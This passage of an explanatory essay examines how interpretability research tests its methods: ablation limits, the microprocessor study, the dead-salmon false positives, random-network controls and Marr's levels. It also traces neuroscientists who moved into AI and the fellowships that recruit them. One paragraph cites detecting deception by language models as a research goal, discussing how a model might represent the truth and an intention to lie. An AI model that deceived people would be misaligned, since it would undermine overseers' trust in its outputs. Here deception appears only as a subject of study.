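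A more fundamental objection is that too many experiments may be needed. According to *Trading places*, fully understanding a circuit can require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Testing them one at a time takes 144 ablations and testing every pair takes 10,296, but there are about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations of heads.

This result covers the worst case, and real networks may be easier to search. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating one attention layer left most later attention layers almost unchanged, so many combinations may not be worth testing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids most of the search by starting from a known circuit. However, *Trading places* notes that even approximate versions of the problem can be intractable. Researchers can find backups with these shortcuts, but they will rarely be able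 to show that they have found them all.

Removing a single unit can also fail to reveal a feature that many units share. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, studied a small language model in which some units compute explicit logical combinations, such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer distinguished common function words and punctuation from content words. Removing it changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.001 nats, which is negligible. Removing the feature's direction from the layer's output raised the error 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a feature that marked sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

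Oskin concludes that researchers should ablate directions instead of units in a redundant network. That is good advice, but the reported numbers exaggerate the contrast. Oskin reports the unit's effect in nats and the direction's effect as a ratio, so the two can't be compared directly. The control was a random direction, which tends to carry very little of the activity in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A direction that carried as much activity as the feature would have been a harder test. The model is also unusual and has only 125 million parameters, so the exact ratios may not apply to other models.

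Researchers can best answer most of these objections by predicting more than a loss of performance. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs and working out which quantities an intervention should and should not change. The experiment that swapped one character count for another in Claude 3.5 Haiku did this well. General damage could make a model worse at placing line breaks, but would be unlikely to make it behave as though the line had a different length.

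## Testing the methods themselves

Nobody knows in advance how a brain or a language model works, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found the real mechanism or only a plausible story. Researchers can check with a known-answer test, applying the method to a system whose workings they already know to see whether it recovers them. Olshausen and Field did this in 1996 when they ran their algorithm on images built from known elements. But such test data are usually simple and tend to suit the method, so passing is weak evidence that the method will work on anything harder.

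In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined his colleagues shooting metal particles at many identical radios and noting which damaged parts went with which faults. He thought they would understand the radio only when they could repair a broken one.

### A microprocessor as a test animal

For *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) wanted a system more complicated than a radio but still completely understood. They chose the MOS 6502. That chip and the nearly identical 6507 ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. Another team had already removed the 6502's casing with acid, photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) are connected. A simulation based on this wiring was accurate enough to run real games.

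Jonas and Kording therefore had a complete wiring diagram, a noiseless recording of every part and the ability to disable any part, all of which neuroscientists lack. They used Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as "behaviours". The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play the games, so they studied ten seconds of each one starting up.

They also knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts needed to carry it out. To add two numbers, for example, the arithmetic unit takes them from small stores called registers. The unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

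They started with the wiring, using an algorithm to sort the transistors in one region into types by their connections and positions. Some of the types made sense, such as one containing the transistors that hold a value between ticks of the clock. But the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and the types didn't show how it carries out an instruction. Similarly, as He and colleagues note, a full map of the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans* wasn't enough to explain its behaviour.

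Jonas and Kording next lesioned the transistors one at a time, forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. They found 1,560 transistors whose lesions stopped all three games, 200 that stopped two and 186 that stopped only one. Transistors in the last group help to perform simple operations such as addition, though someone who didn't know the design might call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". There is little reason to expect the same pattern in a fourth game.

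For tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted a transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single clean peak. But they knew from the design that none of the five transistors they illustrated has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. They thought the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

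Analyses of joint activity gave results that looked remarkably like a brain's:

| Analysis | What it returned | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but the group switched together far more than independent parts would | The interactions are very simple |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
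| Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another's future | Registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not influence the registers | The influence runs both ways |
| Reduction of all 3,510 transistors to six signals | Some signals matched the chip's clock, and one matched its switching between reading and writing memory | Both variables are real, but neither explains what the chip computes |

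The last result is the most awkward for neuroscientists, because the method found variables that matter to the chip, and in a brain study a match like that would usually count as a success. Jonas and Kording concluded that these methods could not explain how the processor works, even with unlimited data.

Neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one ability, but Jonas and Kording could only watch the chip start a game, and they acknowledged that this made the test harsher. The lesions would have been far more informative if the chip had been repeating the same sum. They also pointed out that someone who knew processors contain adders could have looked for one. So the study is strong evidence against recording everything and running the standard analyses, but much weaker evidence against experiments that test a specific hypothesis. Interpretability researchers are well placed to do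 such experiments because they can choose a model's input exactly.

### Testing tools on networks nobody understands

In 2022, Lindsay proposed that neuroscientists test their tools on artificial neural networks. These networks resemble brains more than a processor does, since they learn their connections and their units sum weighted inputs. Some networks trained to recognise objects also predict activity in primate visual cortex. But Lindsay argued that a network needn't work like a brain to be a fair test, as long as its data don't violate the tool's assumptions. A good tool should reveal when two animals solve the same task in different ways, and it should also reveal when an animal and a network do.

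Researchers don't know how a trained network works either, and Lindsay counted this as an advantage for testing methods. People who already know the answer may steer the analysis towards it without noticing, and those who build their own test data tend to include the tidy mechanisms they expect to find. In a small example from the microprocessor study, Jonas and Kording chose six signals by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results.

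When the right answer isn't known, researchers have to check a tool by testing predictions based on its results. They apply the tool, turn the result into a hypothesis about how the network works, and run the experiment most likely to refute it. If the prediction fails, the explanation they drew from the tool is wrong. Lindsay didn't trust the feeling of having understood something, and quoted the philosopher Carl Craver's remark that the pleasure of understanding is often "indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

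Researchers also have fewer excuses when they study an artificial network. In an animal study, they can blame an unexplained result on an area they didn't record or a change in the animal's state. Lindsay wanted researchers to document failures too, because analyses that yield nothing often go unpublished, which makes the tools look better than they are.

The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes close to what Lindsay asked for, because the team found a curve they hadn't been looking for and then confirmed its role by intervening on it.

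A correct prediction is good evidence for an explanation only if rival explanations predict something else. The two French-speaking networks described earlier, one with a backup component and one without, would pass all the same ablation tests. Testing methods on networks with known answers can still catch mistakes like this. It also allows measurements that are impossible on a real language model, such as the share of true features that a sparse autoencoder recovers.

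### The dead salmon

A method can also give a positive result when there is no real effect. The best-known demonstration is *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The researchers scanned a dead salmon with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to work out what emotion each person was feeling.

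They then compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of 8,064 voxels, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

The threshold was *p* < 0.001, which means that a voxel with no real response passes about once in a thousand tests. With 8,064 voxels, about eight should pass by chance. If the voxels were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be

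$$1 - 0.999^{8064} \approx 99.97\%$$

Signals from neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, and the usual processing blurs them further. False positives therefore appear in clusters, which look more convincing than scattered dots.

Statisticians commonly correct for multiple tests in two ways. The first limits the probability of even one false positive. Its simplest version divides the threshold by the number of tests, so limiting that probability to 5% would require *p* < 0.000006 in each voxel. The second limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. Bennett and colleagues tried a version of each, and no voxels remained significant under either, even when they relaxed the limit to 25%.

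The standard software already included these corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. In the longer journal version, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant studies (74%) in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 (21%) had.

The same arithmetic applies when researchers search a network for units that respond to a concept. Testing GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons at *p* < 0.001 would turn up about 300 by chance. Choosing the units with the strongest correlation and then reporting that correlation also gives too high a figure, because some of them were chosen partly due to noise. Researchers can avoid this by selecting units on one half of the data and measuring them on the other.

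### Random networks as controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has many results like the dead salmon's. Probes, sparse autoencoders, causal analyses and feature attribution (scoring the parts of an input by their influence on the output) have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An early example was the shuffled transformer whose features got better automated scores than the original's.

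The comparison with the salmon is inexact. The salmon's voxels contained only noise, so a stricter threshold made the result disappear. The activations of a network with random weights do carry information about its input, because random layers scramble the embeddings of different words without making them identical. A probe can read a good deal from the scrambled embeddings, even when the researcher corrects strictly for multiple tests. The mistake is to conclude that the network learned to represent what the probe found.

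Méloux and colleagues therefore compare a trained network with random versions of itself. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy, then repeats the whole procedure on $B$ random networks. If $k$ of them score at least as well as the trained one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. If two match it, *p* is 3/21, or about 0.14.

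They tried this on three claims about language models. For the first, they used probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations in each layer of BERT. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer, but on none did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 random versions of BERT. This isn't very surprising, since a model that ignores word order can classify reviews well, and a random network preserves much of the information about which words are present. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a test on more than 1,000 sentences might have confirmed that advantage.

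The result was clearer for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, where only probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The other layers also carry information about parts of speech, but much of it is available from the words themselves. Comparing the probes with guessing can't separate the information BERT computed from the information already in its input.

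For the third claim, Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. For comparison, they randomised the layers above the embeddings but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings, and by the end of the model they did clearly better than the random ones. So the model does learn something about geography in its layers, but much of what a probe finds in the last layer was already in the embeddings.

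The right control depends on the claim. Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can do when there is nothing to learn. Rotating a layer's activations preserves all the information in them but mixes the units together, so it is a good control for claims that individual units are special. Several of these controls need at most one extra run of the model. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is and how much of the behaviour it fails to explain. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses to test.

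Random networks can't help when several explanations fit the trained network equally well. Méloux and colleagues call such a problem non-identifiable, and consider this the main cause of the field's false discoveries. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking that the behaviour survives. In the French-speaking network where components A and B are both always active, A and B each pass this test on their own. They are also equally simple, so preferring the simpler circuit doesn't help. But if researchers ablate only A, the network still replies in French, so A can't be the whole explanation. The same experiment on B shows that B can't be either. When no available experiment separates the explanations, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all of them.

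### Marr's three levels

Two explanations can also seem to compete when they answer different questions. Neuroscientists often sort these questions using three levels that the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982. He and colleagues illustrate the levels with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds prices. At the level of algorithm and representation, it might store prices as decimal numbers, add the last digits first and carry a 1 when the sum reaches ten. At the level of implementation, either metal gears or a silicon chip could perform those steps.

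Knowing how a system works at one level only partly tells us how it works at the others. Someone who knows only that the register adds can't tell whether it uses decimal or binary numbers. Breaking it in a particular way could reveal which it uses. If a decimal register could no longer carry, it would give 27 + 15 as 32, which is much more informative than a blank display.

He and colleagues asked interpretability researchers to say which level each claim concerns, and to pay more attention to the computational level. In their example, deception, researchers have mostly looked for the components involved, but they also need to decide what would count as lying by a model, when a model would lie, and how it would represent both the truth and the intention to deceive. Otherwise, they might mistake a circuit that produces errors for one that produces lies.

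At about the same time, Vilas and colleagues argued in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) that the field lacked a general framework for developing and refining its explanations, which left its usefulness open to doubt. Cognitive neuroscientists had already dealt with very similar criticisms, but most defenders of interpretability had not noticed. Vilas and colleagues wanted researchers to use "mutual constraints", where findings at one level narrow the possibilities at another. For instance, a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which rules out any algorithm that needs more sequential steps than the layers can provide. Researchers can also reason from a model's behavior to its internals. A model can't break lines correctly without some estimate of the line width, so they know to look for one.

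Marr's levels help researchers organise claims, but not test them. Jonas and Kording discussed the levels too, and still couldn't work out the algorithm from the transistors.

### Five principles and a claim about BERT

Hu and colleagues focus on the steps between a result and a mechanism. They propose five principles, plus a "Principle 0" about measurement that applies to all of them. The principles would apply, for example, to the claim that BERT's middle layers work out each word's part of speech and that BERT uses this information. BERT is trained mainly to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides.

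| Principle | What a researcher would need to find out about BERT |
|---|---|
| 0. Every inference depends on how it was measured | Whether the result survives a different baseline, probe or set of sentences |
| 1. The object of explanation is a hypothesis | Whether to study a whole layer, a few units or a pattern of attention |
| 2. Represented information may not be used | Whether BERT fills in words less well without it |
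| 3. A causal effect doesn't reveal a causal role | What the later layers do with it |
| 4. A list of roles isn't an organisation | Which components work out the part of speech, which depend on them, and whether any are backups |
| 5. A mechanism should have something that stays the same | Whether the explanation holds for other models and training runs, and at which level |

The probes satisfy only the first few items on this list. Using random networks instead of guessing as the baseline changed which layers stood out. Probes also can't show that BERT uses the information they detect.

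To test the causal role, a researcher could give BERT the sentence "They watched her duck and", followed by a hidden word. That word might be "goose" if "duck" is a noun, or "run" if it is a verb. The researcher could then shift the activations for "duck" from the noun direction towards the verb direction. If BERT uses parts of speech as claimed, the hidden word should become more likely to be a verb and less likely to be a noun, while predictions in unrelated parts of the text should stay much the same.

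Even a clear result would not show how the components work together or whether the same components do the same job in another model. Hu and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues and by Merullo and colleagues in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks or model sizes, although the components that carried it out changed. A claim about the algorithm might therefore hold in another model even if a claim about layer 6 does not. For this reason, Hu and colleagues treat the choice of object as something to revisit at the end.

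The principles are sensible and make it easy to see which steps a study has skipped. They don't specify how much evidence any step needs, and Hu and colleagues accept that a single study may address only some of them. The random-network test is a useful complement because it sets a threshold, though only for the question it was built to answer.

### Whether the tools can work at all

*Trading places*, an essay published in The Transmitter by April 2026, is more pessimistic. It describes neuroscience and machine learning as swapping aims. Neuroscientists increasingly judge models by how well they predict brain activity, and the Brain-Score project ranks them on a leaderboard. Machine learning researchers, who used to care mainly about prediction, increasingly want causal explanations and have adopted neuroscience's tools to find them.

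The essay argues that prediction can't replace explanation. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, but it can also cause headaches. A program might use the headaches to predict which patients are improving. Treating the headaches would ruin that prediction without affecting the improvement, because the headaches don't cause it. To find the cause, researchers have to measure and manipulate the parts of the system.

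Interpretability researchers do exactly that, but *Trading places* argues that they will run into the same trouble as neuroscientists. It points to the exponential size of a complete search, to interventions that attribute a function to the wrong components, and to low-dimensional summaries that fail on new data. It adds that neuroscientists have known for nearly a decade that their tools can fail on modestly complex circuitry, but keep using them largely because they have nothing better.

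Méloux and colleagues are more hopeful about artificial networks, though they weren't responding to the essay. Besides having the kind of access Olah lists, researchers can construct their own controls. Nobody can compare a monkey with 100 monkeys that have the same anatomy but random synapses. Access wasn't enough in the microprocessor study, but Jonas and Kording blamed the approaches neuroscientists were taking and expected better theories and cleaner experiments to help.

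The essay is most convincing about complete explanations. Researchers have no known way to list every circuit in a large model, and no way to check such a list. The essay is less convincing about narrower claims, such as how one model places line breaks. Researchers can test a claim like that against rival explanations without searching every combination of components, and the evidence doesn't depend on understanding the rest of the model.

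## Researchers who changed fields, and the fellowships that recruit

Some methods were applied to artificial networks because a neuroscientist changed fields. Such a move is more direct evidence of influence than a resemblance between two methods, as long as the researcher was using the method, or something close to it, before the move. Otherwise, it shows only that someone with neuroscience training now studies artificial networks.

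### Sussillo and Morcos

David Sussillo is the clearest example. He took a degree in computer science and a PhD in neuroscience at Columbia University, then worked on brain recordings with Krishna Shenoy at Stanford. According to Growing up in Science's *David Sussillo* (2022), he then spent six years at Google Brain, an AI research group, trying to understand how artificial networks work. In 2013 he and Barak published their method for finding fixed points, and in 2019 he and Maheswaranathan's team used it on sentiment classifiers.

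Sussillo and Barak had developed the method on artificial networks, so using it in interpretability was a small step. Sussillo hasn't entirely left neuroscience. The Transmitter's *David Sussillo* lists his main job as a research post at Meta, but he is also an adjunct professor at Stanford with ties to its neuroscience institute.

Ari Morcos also moved from neuroscience to machine learning. His 2016 thesis was on the dynamics of neural populations in parietal cortex while an animal accumulates evidence for a decision (*Morcos, Ari Simon*, Harvard DASH). Two years later, at DeepMind, he led the study that ablated units to test whether selective ones matter more. His measure of selectivity came from neuroscience. The doubt about selective units may have come from there too, since his PhD was on what neurons do jointly, but that is a guess. According to a biography from ICLR, a machine learning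 conference, his later interests at Meta included some familiar from neuroscience, such as comparing representations across networks, and others that have little to do with it, such as the properties of training data.

### Bricken, and two accounts of sparse autoencoders

Trenton Bricken, who led the 2023 work on sparse autoencoders at Anthropic, has a PhD in systems biology, but his thesis is largely about brains. In *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), he looks for cases where artificial networks and brains both use sparse activity, in which only a small fraction of neurons are active at once.

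The first chapter compares attention in transformers with Sparse Distributed Memory, a model of human memory that Pentti Kanerva published in 1988. In Kanerva's model, each memory has an address in a space of many dimensions and is stored in every neuron near that address. A query reads from all the neurons near its own address. A memory contributes more to the result when it shares more of these neurons with the query, and the number they share falls roughly exponentially as their addresses get further apart. Attention also weights earlier tokens by an exponential function of how well they match the current one. Bricken and Cengiz Pehlevan showed that the two calculations are nearly the same under certain conditions, and found that GPT-2 meets them. Kanerva's model also maps well onto the wiring of the cerebellum. The analogy was drawn after the fact, since the engineers who designed attention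 didn't base it on Kanerva's work.

Another chapter is closer to interpretability. Bricken trained networks on images with added random noise. The networks became sparse without any explicit penalty on activity, and their units developed receptive fields like those in biological visual systems.

The last chapter of Bricken's thesis is the 2023 paper. He writes that the method for undoing superposition "builds directly on work around sparse coding" in research on how the brain represents images. He had also been a visiting researcher at the Redwood Center in Berkeley, and he thanks Kanerva and Bruno Olshausen as collaborators. Olshausen co-developed the 1996 model of visual cortex that Bricken cites.

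Amodei, who runs the company where Bricken did this work, describes sparse autoencoders as "an existing technique from signal processing" and doesn't mention sparse coding in the brain. Bricken stressed the connection to the brain, which suited his thesis on what brains and machines share. Both accounts are defensible because the mathematics has a history in neuroscience and in signal processing. The method would probably have reached language models without Bricken, since Sharkey's group was already trying it.

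Demba Ba claims that sparse autoencoders became popular for language models after his group's work at Harvard. Ba sat on Bricken's thesis committee, a connection the citations don't reveal. But in his acknowledgements, Bricken thanks the committee in general terms, for making his work more relevant and rigorous, and says he built on Olshausen's and Kanerva's research.

### Lindsey and Shai

Jack Lindsey did his PhD at Columbia's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, where he studied how changes in the connections between neurons produce learning. At Anthropic he leads a team that, according to MATS's *Jack Lindsey*, studies things like introspection, personas and representations of emotion in language models. Lindsey said "I'm not sure it does" when his father asked him in a podcast interview, *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), how research on animal brains qualifies him to do this.

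He then said that neuroscientists spend a lot of time asking how large numbers of simple units together produce a behaviour such as movement, and that he now asks the same about arithmetic or the recall of facts. This way of thinking is probably useful, but it isn't a method, and many people without neuroscience training share it. A big reason he moved was that recording from animals is difficult, though he added that researchers still don't really understand language models despite having complete access to them.

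Adam Shai's neuroscience training may have helped him mainly because the intuitions it gave him failed. He had spent more than a decade in the field and was training rats and recording their neurons when ChatGPT came out. In the interview *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025), he recalls thinking that he had good intuitions about the mechanisms of intelligence, but when he studied the transformer, they seemed "completely incorrect".

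Shai later founded a research organisation, Simplex, with the physicist Paul Riechers. Their approach comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies which features of the past help predict the future. An ideal predictor that doesn't know the hidden state of its source must assign a probability to each possible state and update these probabilities with each new observation. Each set of probabilities can be plotted as a point, and for some simple sources the points form a fractal, a shape that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and Riechers found the predicted fractal in the activations of a small transformer.

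Adam Shai moved into interpretability from neuroscience, but the central idea in his work with Paul Riechers came from Riechers, a physicist. Filan (2024) notes in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* that Riechers was the one with a background in that theory. Shai says that interpretability is very similar to the neuroscience he used to do. He also thinks that researchers in both fields lack a clear idea of what an explanation should look like, much the same complaint that Jonas and Kording made after studying a microprocessor.

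### Other skills that came with them

Amodei also trained in neuroscience. His entry on Neurotree, an academic genealogy site, lists a 2011 Princeton thesis on measuring and understanding the collective behaviour of neural circuits. He helped decide what to fund, but hasn't introduced a particular method. He writes that when he, Olah and others founded Anthropic, they made interpretability central to the company and directed it at language models. That decision may have mattered more to the field than most methods did, though his neuroscience training may not have been the reason for it.

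Nicholas Sofroniew contributed to neuroscience largely by helping to build tools. According to SynBioBeta's *Nicholas Sofroniew*, he has a background in systems neuroscience and mathematics, worked at the Janelia Research Campus, and helped develop a microscope and napari, a program for viewing and analysing scientific images. He later led Anthropic's research on how language models represent emotions.

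Nick Turner came to Anthropic from connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. As a graduate student in Sebastian Seung's laboratory at Princeton, he used artificial neural networks to detect synapses in electron microscope images and built software to do it at scale. Little of the science carries over directly, because a language model's connections are already known, but the engineering may be more useful. Turner also ran an online reading group on interpretability before he joined the company.

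Some neuroscientists instead took up methods from machine learning. Isaac Kauvar developed tools at Stanford for recording activity across the whole cortex, and then studied artificial agents alongside animals. His page, *Isaac V Kauvar*, lists a 2024 paper that used a gradient-based interpretability method to keep such agents from being misled by distractions. Gradients, a standard tool of machine learning, measure how much a small change in each part of the input would change the output.

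These careers are a poor basis for estimating how much neuroscience has influenced the field, because they include only people who moved and stayed, most of whom work or have worked at a few large companies. Some may also have chosen neuroscience because they were already interested in AI. Bricken traces his interest in both subjects to a book he read at school, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is about the dangers of advanced AI. The book may have led him both to neuroscience and, later, to Anthropic.

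### The language researchers who were already there

Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", didn't train as a neuroscientist and said in 2021 that he knew little about neuroscience. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a history in which neuroscience plays only a small part. It is about the relationship between two groups who study language models. One came out of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, and the other grew up around Olah's circuits work and the AI safety movement.

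Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image network's answer. Much of machine learning was then about images. More than three times as many 2020 papers at ICML, one of the field's largest conferences, cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the main NLP conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the circuits approach was new and important for image networks.

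This kind of research was less new for language. NLP researchers had been publishing analyses of linguistic structure inside networks since at least 2016. They trained probes, studied attention patterns, looked for neurons that track sentiment or syntax, and often checked their findings by intervening on the network. They held the first BlackBoxNLP workshop in 2018, and their main conference added a track for this work in 2020. When Olah's colleagues turned to language models in 2021, they didn't engage with this community. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022.

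As a result, they argue, newcomers keep reinventing methods and repeating old debates. One example is the use of random networks as controls. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and they proposed better baselines. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues were still urging the field to use such controls, using a memorable example from neuroscience, the dead salmon. Interpretability researchers could have learned the same lesson from the NLP researchers, who studied the same kind of model.

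This weakens many arguments for the influence of neuroscience. If a warning about probes appears in neuroscience, then in NLP, and then in mechanistic interpretability, interpretability researchers are as likely to have taken it from NLP as from neuroscience. The influence may also have been indirect. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some NLP researchers already used "mechanisms" to mean a network's internal algorithms, in the sense of Marr's levels, so Marr's ideas about vision could have reached interpretability through NLP.

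Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community and have a stake in how much credit it gets, but the dates of the papers support their account. Their division of the field has no obvious place for someone like Sussillo, who came to language networks from neuroscience rather than through either community. They distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic", two technical and two cultural. The narrow technical meaning covers explanations that identify causes inside the network, and the broad one covers any study of its internals. The narrow cultural meaning covers work by people from the newer community, and the broad one covers all research on interpreting language models. Sussillo's study of sentiment classifiers is mechanistic in at least the broad technical sense, though few people would consider him part of the movement.

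The split may also explain some of the "substantial cultural resistance" that Amodei says mechanistic interpretability meets in academia. He finds the resistance bizarre, and mentions reports that ICML rejected a popular workshop on flimsy grounds. Academics who had done similar work for years had an understandable reason to resist when it returned under a new name with more money behind it. Saphra and Wiegreffe think many NLP researchers are now adopting the label because of that money.

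### Companies that want neuroscientists

By late 2025, AI companies were recruiting neuroscientists more actively. *Now hiring* (Jones, 2025), an article on the news site Semafor, calls neuroscientist the hottest job at these companies and gives two possible reasons. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than comparable computer hardware, so it may suggest ways to save energy. Neuroscientists also have experience with methods for explaining what a network does.

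Researchers also had reasons to leave universities. Jones cites an estimate that by June 2025 the US government had cut $323 million in neuroscience-related grants from the National Institutes of Health. Matthew Law of OpenAI told Jones that companies were looking beyond computer science graduates partly because the supply of AI developers was running out. That would make neuroscientists attractive for their general technical skills, regardless of their knowledge of the brain.

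The article is weak evidence about interpretability. It gives no figures for hiring and describes only one neuroscientist's move. Aldo Battista, who had studied how the brain chooses between options such as what to have for dinner, left New York University for Meta to work on the networks that recommend content on social media. The connection between his research and his new job is clear enough, but the job isn't to explain how the networks work.

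Earlier that year, Amodei had urged neuroscientists in particular to consider interpretability, because data are much easier to collect from artificial networks and some of the conclusions might apply to brains. A job advertisement for Anthropic's interpretability team compares the work to biology or neuroscience, but also to reverse engineering a computer program.

### Olah at Cosyne

Olah made the appeal directly to neuroscientists in 2026, in his keynote at the Cosyne conference in Lisbon, which had 1,366 attendees. He asked the organisers not to post the talk online, so the account in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* relies on one attendee's memory, notes taken in a dark auditorium, and articles looked up later.

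Olah, speaking by video link, said the moment was too important for an ordinary talk and listed his worries, including AI weapons, authoritarian governments strengthened by AI, and the possibility that models deserve moral consideration. He argued against dismissing language models as mere predictors of text, because predicting long passages well eventually requires some understanding of what they are about. He answered the claim that progress in AI was only engineering by saying that evolution had also worked by endless tinkering and had produced the brain.

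Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns of activity in a language model that correspond to emotions such as happiness and anger, and showed that strengthening or weakening these patterns changes what the model does. The patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. The researchers found no lasting activity that would amount to a mood of the model's own, and they stress that their results don't imply any subjective experience.

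Olah told the neuroscientists that they had two to three years to affect how AI turns out. Near the end, he showed a photograph of the physicist Enrico Fermi and his family as refugees in 1939 and said he felt a kinship with Fermi.

Some of the audience took this badly. People applauded a hostile question and posted memes in the conference chat. Another attendee later said the memes were in poor taste because Olah had seemed stressed. The attendee who wrote the account found the urgency exasperating and the claims self-important, but respected what AI researchers had built. If that writer is right that the neuroscientists most drawn to AI had already left, Olah was recruiting from the people least likely to be persuaded.

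Applause is easier to notice than quiet interest, though, and a recruiter needs to persuade only a few people. If 1% of the conference's attendees had later applied for a job in interpretability, that would be about 14 people, which is a lot of potential hires for a research team. We can't tell from one account of the evening whether anyone applied.

### How the fellowships work

Fellowships let researchers try a new field without committing to a career in it. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, leaves much of the selection to those mentors. One of them is Lee Sharkey, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. Cunningham and colleagues built on his early work on sparse autoencoders. MATS's *Lee Sharkey* says he looks for signs that a candidate can think scientifically, relevant mathematics, engineering skill, serious engagement with AI safety,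 and enough conscientiousness to finish a project. He doesn't score candidates against this list. In an earlier cohort, he chose some people who were outstanding in one respect and others who were good at everything, and thought this worked well.

Sharkey and each fellow discuss project ideas until they agree on one, because he thinks people do better research when they care about the direction. The project should still draw on his interests, which include parameter decomposition. This method splits a network's weights into simpler parts, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits its activations.

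Goodfire announced a fellowship of its own in 2025. Several fellows were to work full-time in San Francisco for three months, each collaborating with a senior researcher. By the end, each had to produce a co-authored paper, a product or a piece of software infrastructure. Goodfire paid the fellows and covered their computing costs, and exceptional fellows could move into permanent research jobs at the company.

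The Shanahan Foundation Fellowship at the Allen Institute in Seattle brings people into neuroscience. The institute has collected very large datasets on the mammalian brain and wants people who can analyse them. Each year it selects up to three researchers who have finished a PhD in a quantitative field within the past three years. Applicants submit a research plan, shortlisted applicants give talks online, and some of them are then interviewed in person. The fellowship lasts three years, with a starting salary of $106,780. Fellows have mentors at the institute and the University of Washington, and attend a two-week summer course on the brain.

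The institute's publication list for the fellowship includes a 2023 preprint on using attention to discover causal relationships in recordings of neural activity. So researchers can also bring methods from machine learning into neuroscience.

The *Kempner AI Fellows Program* at Harvard's Kempner Institute takes people early in their careers, with a bachelor's or master's degree, for one-year terms up to a total of three years. One of its three posts in 2026 involved training large models to predict brain activity from recordings across many regions, though the programme itself is not an interpretability programme.

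| Programme | Whom it looks for | Who sets the project | Place of neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Sharkey's stream | Researchers with scientific, mathematical and engineering skills and an interest in safety | Mentor and fellow agree on it | Not among the criteria |
| Goodfire | Early- to mid-career researchers and engineers with strong machine learning | Fellow works within one of the company's directions | Not among the example skills |
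| Shanahan | Recent PhDs in quantitative fields | Fellow, using the institute's data | Experience not needed |
| Kempner | Graduates with strong machine learning | Fellow joins an investigator's project | Relevant to one of three posts |

Neither interpretability fellowship lists neuroscience as a desired skill, which is surprising after the appeals from Amodei and Olah. Goodfire's eight examples of useful skills include signal processing and causal inference, which many neuroscientists know, but most of the others concern training models or running large computer systems. Sharkey calls the work "digital neuroscience" and says it is much easier than the biological kind, but he doesn't list neuroscience among the things he looks for. A neuroscientist could qualify for either programme, but would need to do so through programming and mathematical skills.

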